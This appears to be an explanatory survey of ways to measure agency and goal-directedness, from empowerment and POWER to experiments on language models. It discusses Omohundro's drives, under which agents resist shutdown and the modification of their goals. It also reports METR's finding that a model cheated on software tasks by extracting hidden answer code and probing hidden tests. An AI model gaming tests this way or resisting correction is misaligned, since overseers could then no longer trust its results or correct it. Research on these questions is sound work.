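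A measure that depends on a frame can still be useful. A passenger walking forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, and anyone can check both. Likewise, once the variables, candidate goals and test situations are fixed, it is a fact about the mouse that wanting cheese predicts its moves 0.19 nats better than guessing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds similarly to the worry that goals are only a matter of interpretation, pointing out that such measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

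For the mouse with the unreliable nose, the measurer could work out one score from the other by knowing how accurate the nose is. But there is no general rule for converting agency scores between frames, as there is for speeds. Scores are therefore comparable only within a frame, for example between two versions of the same system in the same tests.

If the measurer fixed a short list of goals beforehand, a high score for one of them is strong evidence that the behaviour is organized around that goal or something closely connected to it. Low scores for every goal on the list don't rule out a goal that was left off, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low when an agent pursues a variable that the measurer didn't think to measure.

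## Rating agents by the means that most goals share

Taylor's proposal needs no list of candidate goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, and it is convergent if it helps with almost any final goal. Energy is an example, since a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer both need it. Taylor suggests, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. "Tends to" refers to performance across many situations, so an agent can still count as intelligent when a good plan fails through bad luck.

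### Why most goals share some means

The usual list of such goals goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, improve themselves, and protect their utility functions from modification. He called these drives, meaning that they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them. In an example from Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot that cares only about winning at chess tries to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win while unplugged.

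Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a certain desert, and solar panels there would repay the energy it takes to build them. The argument then has three steps:

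1. The agent has a plan that leaves the desert alone. If it also builds the panels, using only energy that the plan leaves idle, it can still carry out the rest of the plan.
2. The agent is indifferent to the desert, so its final utility is at least as high as before.
3. If the extra energy makes a better plan possible elsewhere, its final utility is higher.

The agent therefore has a reason to build the panels unless it has no use for the energy or cares about the desert. These exceptions make its competence hard to measure, because an agent that leaves the desert empty may be incompetent, may like deserts, or may already have all the energy it needs.

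### Measuring intelligence before looking for goals

Most of the other measures need a goal before they can produce a score. Taylor reverses the order by first fixing a measure of intelligence, then comparing agents of the same design that score equally to find what still differs between them. The two maximizers differ in what they manufacture once they have gathered their energy, and this looks like a final goal. With mice, the remaining difference may not look like one, because a mouse's brain may contain only learned estimates of how good various situations are, and no list of things it ultimately wants.

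Taylor illustrates this with a world of three states, called start, left and right. From start, the agent can move to left or right, where it stays forever. A value function scores each state by how good it is to be there, including as a route to other states. Taylor's version has no separate rewards or discounting, so each state's value must equal the highest expected value the agent can get with its next move.

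Left and right lead only to themselves, so their values can be anything, say 3 and 7. The value of start must then be 7, and the agent goes right. If we lower the value of right to 1, the value of start must fall to 3, and the agent goes left. It has a new goal and pursues it just as competently. But raising only the value of start to 10 doesn't give the agent a different goal, because no available move is worth 10. Only the values of left and right can be chosen freely, and they work like a utility function over final states.

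The free numbers are harder to find in larger worlds. For example, two states that lead only to each other must have the same value, so we can't set their values separately. Other changes to an agent alter its competence as well as its behaviour. Taylor's example is a habit of digging a ditch and filling it in again, which wastes effort the agent could have used to gather resources.

The method is attractive because it doesn't assume that every agent has a final goal. But it requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on goals. Otherwise, some differences in what agents want will show up as differences in how intelligent they are.

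### Empowerment

Taylor gives no formula for her measure, but two existing measures formalize the idea of being well placed to do many things. One is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) describes as the influence that an agent has on its environment and can perceive. For a single step from state s, the formula is

E(s) = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is its sensor reading afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the sensor reading gives about the action. If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A robot in a lift with eight working buttons has 3 bits of empowerment, which falls to zero if the lift breaks. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*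 (2021) points out that a button whose effect the robot could never perceive would add nothing to its empowerment.

The formula contains no goal, so it treats all influence as equally worth having. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show what can go wrong. A robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals, and it has two ways of doing so:

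- It can give the person seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none. There are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment.
- It can disable the switches and let the person achieve any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps, or none. There are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

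A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. Empowerment only partly agreed with a score for how likely an agent was to attain each goal, even in random worlds where every outcome was a possible goal and so no influence was useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.58, so the two measures ranked a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

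Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the measurer looks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which empowerment keeps changing as the number of steps switches between odd and even, so it never settles on a long-run value.

### Average attainable value

Turner and colleagues propose a measure that does include goals, but averages over many of them. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and write their measure in capitals:

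POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the measurer chooses. V*(s, R) is the highest total reward that an agent starting in s could expect if its goal were R, and γ is again the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't influence it. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

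Suppose a courtyard has one door and a hall has three. Each door leads to a different room, which the agent can never leave. Every room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We can calculate the POWER of both places as follows:

1. Let m be the reward of the best room the agent can reach. It collects m at every step after the first, so V*(s, R) − R(s) is m × γ/(1 − γ).
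2. The factor in front cancels γ/(1 − γ), so POWER is the average of m.
3. From the courtyard, there is only one room, and its average reward is 1/2.
4. From the hall, the agent takes the best of three rooms. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, which gives the best one an average of 3/4.

With n doors, the average is n/(n + 1).

| Doors | POWER | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|
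| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

The hundredth door adds almost nothing to POWER, because the agent could nearly always find a good room without it.

These figures depend on the distribution of goals. Suppose a share q of agents want only the courtyard's room, which is worth 1 to them while every other room is worth 0. The rest have random rewards as before. The courtyard's POWER is then q + (1 − q)/2, and the hall's is 3(1 − q)/4. If q is more than one fifth, the courtyard has more POWER than the hall, although it has only one door.

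Turner and colleagues accept that POWER is sensitive to this choice, but they prove a weaker result about having more options. For any distribution of goals, across all the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states, the hall has the higher POWER at least as often as the courtyard does. For example, of the four goals that reward a single room, three favour the hall. But this result counts every reassignment equally, and Turner and colleagues note that some goals may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

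In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that neither favours nor rules out any outcome. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some extent, but that no such goal ranks all the options an agent might face. For instance, a large sum of money may be better for many goals, while a workshop that nobody can sell may be better for many others. POWER gives every state a number only because the measurer supplies a distribution over goals. Tarsney expects power to be a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so Taylor's measure may work less well for agents without that chance.

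### Having options and using them

Both measures rate the agent's position and give little information about the agent itself. A rich heir with poor judgment, for example, still has many options. Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses, and POWER assumes that the agent would always act optimally. Taylor's definition concerns what an agent tends to achieve, so anyone applying it would at least have to check whether the agent gains or loses options over time.

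Even then, a skilled agent can score worse than a clumsy one. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent chooses between two places. It can reach two final states from the first, and from the second it can reach a third state as well as the same two by a longer route. The second place has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But if the rewards are random, the best final state is one of the shared two in two thirds of cases, and going through the second place is then a detour. An agent that always goes straight to what it wants will therefore usually gain less POWER than one that collects options it doesn't need.

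Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that don't act optimally. They observe that anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that people have the power to win. Their formal example has five final states and an astronomically large number of actions. Half the actions at the start lead to a left junction and half to a right one. At the left junction, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. At the right junction, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The table shows the POWER of each place with uniform random rewards, depending on what the agent knows.

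| What the agent knows | Start | Left junction | Right junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two special actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The right junction has more options, but only an agent that knows the two special actions benefits from them.

This version comes closer to rating the agent itself. It takes a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, and averages how well that rule does over many goals. The measurer therefore has to know how the agent would behave with goals it doesn't have, and watching it pursue its actual goal doesn't reveal this. In the comments on her post, Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximizer can steer towards a world with few paperclips. She answered that if it consists of a goal module and everything else,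 everything else could do so even though the whole agent couldn't. A tester who can replace the goal module can directly measure how well the rest of the agent pursues other goals, but many agents, including mice, have no obvious goal module.

### Goals that lower or raise the score

Taylor acknowledges that her measure gives low scores to very impatient agents. Suppose an agent can make one paperclip now or spend this step gathering energy and make three in the next. If it values a paperclip in the next step at a fifth of one now, it should make one now, since three later are worth only 0.6. It acts optimally but gathers no energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument doesn't cover this agent, because in their model only the final state matters and the agent loses nothing by waiting. Extreme patience can also look unintelligent, for example if an agent devotes too many resources to unlikely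 ways to avert the heat death of the universe.

An agent that wants to die as soon as possible scores even lower, because the better it is at this, the less it achieves of anything else. Taylor accepts this too, and says the orthogonality thesis needs conditions to exclude such cases. This is still a problem for a measure meant to recognize capable agents with unusual goals. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem with agents that avoid reward.

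Trying to survive isn't always sensible, even for an agent with an ordinary goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases self-preservation on the claim that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. If the agent could hand over to a stronger machine with the same goals, shutting itself down might be a good decision, but a rating that rewards survival would give it a lower score.

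A more common difficulty is that some goals need few resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't infer how much power agents will pursue from the claim that they will pursue it. Most people want to be paid for their work, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. A bank robber may have more money than an employee without being any better at achieving his own goals.

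Some goals may raise the score instead. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. They would gain computing power that other Newtonian agents with the same abilities never look for. A simpler example is a miser, who keeps accumulating money after an equally capable person has spent theirs on a house. Taylor thinks there may be a universal design for agents in which no goal has this advantage, but expects it to be hard to find.

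The measure therefore doesn't fully separate intelligence from goals, and the reversed method would sometimes count a desire to accumulate things as intelligence. This matters less to someone who mainly wants to know how much an agent is likely to affect the world, because an agent that wants little and takes little should then score low, however intelligent it is.

### Tasks with a single turn

A commenter on Taylor's post objected that Omohundro's drives appear only in games with several turns, where an agent can gain something now and use it later. Someone who answers a single maths question, for example, gains nothing to use later. The commenter thought that intelligence should apply to an agent playing any game, so achieving convergent instrumental goals might measure intelligence but could not define it.

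Taylor agreed that a maths question could be a single turn, but said that important achievements such as inventing new technology take many. She was more interested in cases where AI matters or is dangerous because it pursues convergent instrumental goals. Scoring single answers by accuracy would rate a system that deliberately answers wrongly as unintelligent, the kind of mistake she wanted to avoid. She suggested that if a system can be both intelligent and misaligned within a single turn, there might be a corresponding measure, but she didn't propose one.

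## Measurements on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. Many such models can now also carry out tasks by running commands. In some experiments, the tester assigns a goal in the prompt and scores how well the model pursues it. This is easy to score, but the model may not have adopted the goal. In other experiments, researchers infer a goal from the model's choices. The inferred goal may be the model's own, but only if the assumptions behind the inference are right.

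### When cheating counts as success

Even when the goal is assigned, the tester has to decide what counts as achieving it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need to do it, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

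Sol often cheated. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

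| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

An invented example shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. Three succeed without cheating, four succeed by cheating and three fail. The model's success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. Eight hours is therefore above the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule, below it under the second and equal to it under the third.

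METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

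Counting cheating as a success changes the time horizon because it changes the goal being measured from solving the task within the rules to passing the tests. The figures don't show whether the model itself has either goal. A model that extracts the answer may be optimizing for a high score, or it may treat anything the software lets it do as allowed. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may depend as much on the test as on the model.

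### Ability and effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores how fully a model uses its abilities for an assigned goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. The experiments use virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2 cm.

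The researchers estimate the result with full use of ability in three steps:

1. They give the model a separate task, in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes similar errors about every block and then stacks the two that seem tallest.
3. They repeat the simulation 10,000 times and average the true heights of the towers.

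With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose the simulated builder reaches 16.8 cm, but the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model's score is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67, which means it achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability allows.

The other main tasks follow the same principle. In the second, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers of roughly equal height. Five blocks allow 15 such divisions, and the researchers separately test whether the model can list them, work out the tower heights and pick the best division. In the third, the model also has to build the towers, while each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the work. The fourth task adds the noisy measurements to the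 third.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was too small to be sure. On the third task, neither was perfect, but both scored very high because they built towers about as well as when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others at the larger task, so they scored lower.

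Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

A long conversation could also have made the models perform worse, regardless of effort. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when a prompt said its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

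The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. A test of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only eight models on block-stacking tasks, and the researchers themselves would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, which may behave quite differently, because these often invented the environment's responses.

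The prompt sets the goal in this study, but training may also have taught the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A low score therefore doesn't imply that the model lacks goals. A model that balances tall towers against short answers might be right to measure each block only once. The score also assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the simulated builder will be too weak and the score too high.

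### Judging moves by the model's beliefs

A model can also fail at an assigned goal because it misunderstands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such misunderstandings inside the model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. The model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

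In behavioural tests, the model did worse on harder grids. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way.

But even when there was no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. In another test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal in 71% of attempts, compared with 76% when there was no key. With 100 pairs of attempts, that difference in success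 rate could easily be due to chance.

The researchers trained a probe to find out how the model represented the grid. The probe is a small neural network that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict what is in each square. It identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

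The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe decoded. Suppose the goal is directly above the model, but the decoded map puts it one column to the left. A move to the left is then a mistake on the true map but optimal on the decoded one. The table shows how often this happened.

| Share of possible walls present | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
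|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 20% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistakes would have been optimal if the decoded map were accurate. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. With behaviour alone, a measurer can explain any mistake by assuming some false belief. The main advantage of evidence from inside a model is that a probe can independently indicate what the belief was.

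This evidence is limited because the decoded map accounts for fewer of the model's moves overall than the true map does, 82.5% compared with about 87%. It also explains the fewest mistakes in mazes, where the model makes the most. The researchers improved the fit by allowing up to ten possible positions each for the model and the goal. But adding positions can only make more moves count as optimal, so the improvement alone is not strong evidence that the model planned with an uncertain map.

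It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the map itself or just before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probe had read the map had no effect.

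The activations also contain some information about the model's plans. A second probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning, perhaps because the model was now representing its next step instead of the whole grid. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

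In all of these tests, the researchers gave the model its goal and showed it the whole map. When they hid parts of the map, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps unnecessarily and walked into known dead ends. The researchers dropped the hidden-map tests because they could not tell whether these failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

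### Detecting goal-directedness from training

Researchers can also look for goal-directedness inside a model without specifying a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) estimate which of two kinds of policy a given policy is more likely to be. The first kind is nearly optimal for a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few situations. The second is nearly optimal for rewards spread over all situations. An agent with sparse rewards often has to plan many steps ahead, so they treat the first kind as more goal-directed. If both kinds are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of being the first kind, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

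In artificial worlds with ten states, they also trained a classifier to tell optimized policies from random ones. The best clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed tended to keep moving and to reach states with more exits, much like the agents in Turner and colleagues' work on power.

Xu and Rivera then tried to extend the idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some versions to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of worked maths problems, and others to predict only one randomly chosen token per text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of version from their activations, then applied it to versions trained on a different set of maths problems. It correctly ranked training on one token as the most sparse, followed by ten tokens and then all tokens.

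This is reasonable evidence that a model's activations reflect how it was trained, but it is poor evidence about goals, because the whole interpretation depends on the assumption that sparse training makes a language model more goal-directed. In a maze, a single distant reward forces an agent to plan. Predicting one random token requires no more planning than predicting all of them, and on average it seems to train the model towards the same result, with more noise. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a related criticism, that such methods collect examples of supposedly goal-directed systems and rely on the classifier to learn the right distinction.

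### Preferences fitted to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models prefer when nobody assigns them a goal. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to at least 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had to choose between the two outcomes by answering A or B. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, asked each question ten times.

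There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so a program kept choosing pairs that were likely to be informative. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers vary, each utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. If a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean utility of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the horse about 76% of the time.

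If the fitted utilities predict choices that weren't used to fit them, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains most of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the traveller's three cities. Picking a favourite from each pair at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

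Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. For example, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing, and larger models deviated less from this rule on average. The researchers also tested whether models valued means according to the ends they led to. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and slacking does so 20% of the time. If a promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0, hard work should be worth 7 and slacking 2. In 20 scenarios of this kind, larger models' fitted utilities were closer to this pattern. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced the chance of promotion.

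Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and in larger models they did so almost as well as the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues see this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. As with the grid maps, predicting a utility from the activations does not show that the model uses it to choose.

These results are good evidence that large models rank written descriptions consistently, but weaker evidence that the models have goals of their own. A model that had only learned widely shared opinions, such as that an asteroid impact is worse than receiving a kayak, would also rank descriptions consistently. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models only repeat opinions, but coherence alone can't settle the question.

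Their test of free choices comes closer to measuring optimization. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance if there were many options. But the model doesn't have to act to save the painting, and it gives up nothing by answering. The test measures whether a model's answers agree across two kinds of question, not how hard it would work to bring about what it prefers.

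Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they assume that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second has the same utility as ten in the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The rate grows exponentially with the gap between the utilities, so modest errors in the fit can change it greatly. The researchers add that asking the same model directly may produce a denial of such a preference.

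### Wording, format and indifference

*Utility Engineering* infers a model's goal by assuming that its forced choices express its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues checked this assumption for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by changing the language, punctuation, question wording and option labels. They also put the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities remained strongly correlated across these changes.

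The order of the options mattered in close cases. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. In either order, it took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering A. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their explanation.

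*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability when it tested models on cultural values. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. These changes don't affect what a question means, but they often shifted the models' average answers by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

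The two sets of results are compatible. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* cover outcomes from asteroid impacts to free kayaks, and any two sensible rankings of such different outcomes will correlate strongly. The order of outcomes with similar utilities can still change with the format. Claims about a model's broad preferences are therefore safer than claims about fine comparisons, such as how it values lives in one country relative to another.

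Asking a model to make decisions is closer to the economists' idea of revealed preference than asking about its values. Mazeika and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which language models made rational choices, but only in narrow tasks such as a handful of budget allocations. Khan and colleagues had their five models act as recruiters. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in two contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, which gave 600 pairs, and asked the models which version they preferred. They varied whether the models compared the letters directly or rated them separately, how many points the rating scale had, and whether the models had to give reasons. They report that the preferences were unstable here too, so looking at decisions doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

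Khan and colleagues also repeated part of the work in *Utility Engineering*, except that they let the model answer that it was indifferent. They report that the main findings then failed to replicate. A forced choice can exaggerate a preference, because a model with a very slight leaning may still give the same answer all ten times. The fitted utilities would then be far apart, even though the model would have called the options equal if it could. Averaging over both orders doesn't correct this, because it detects indifference only when the model's answer depends on the order.
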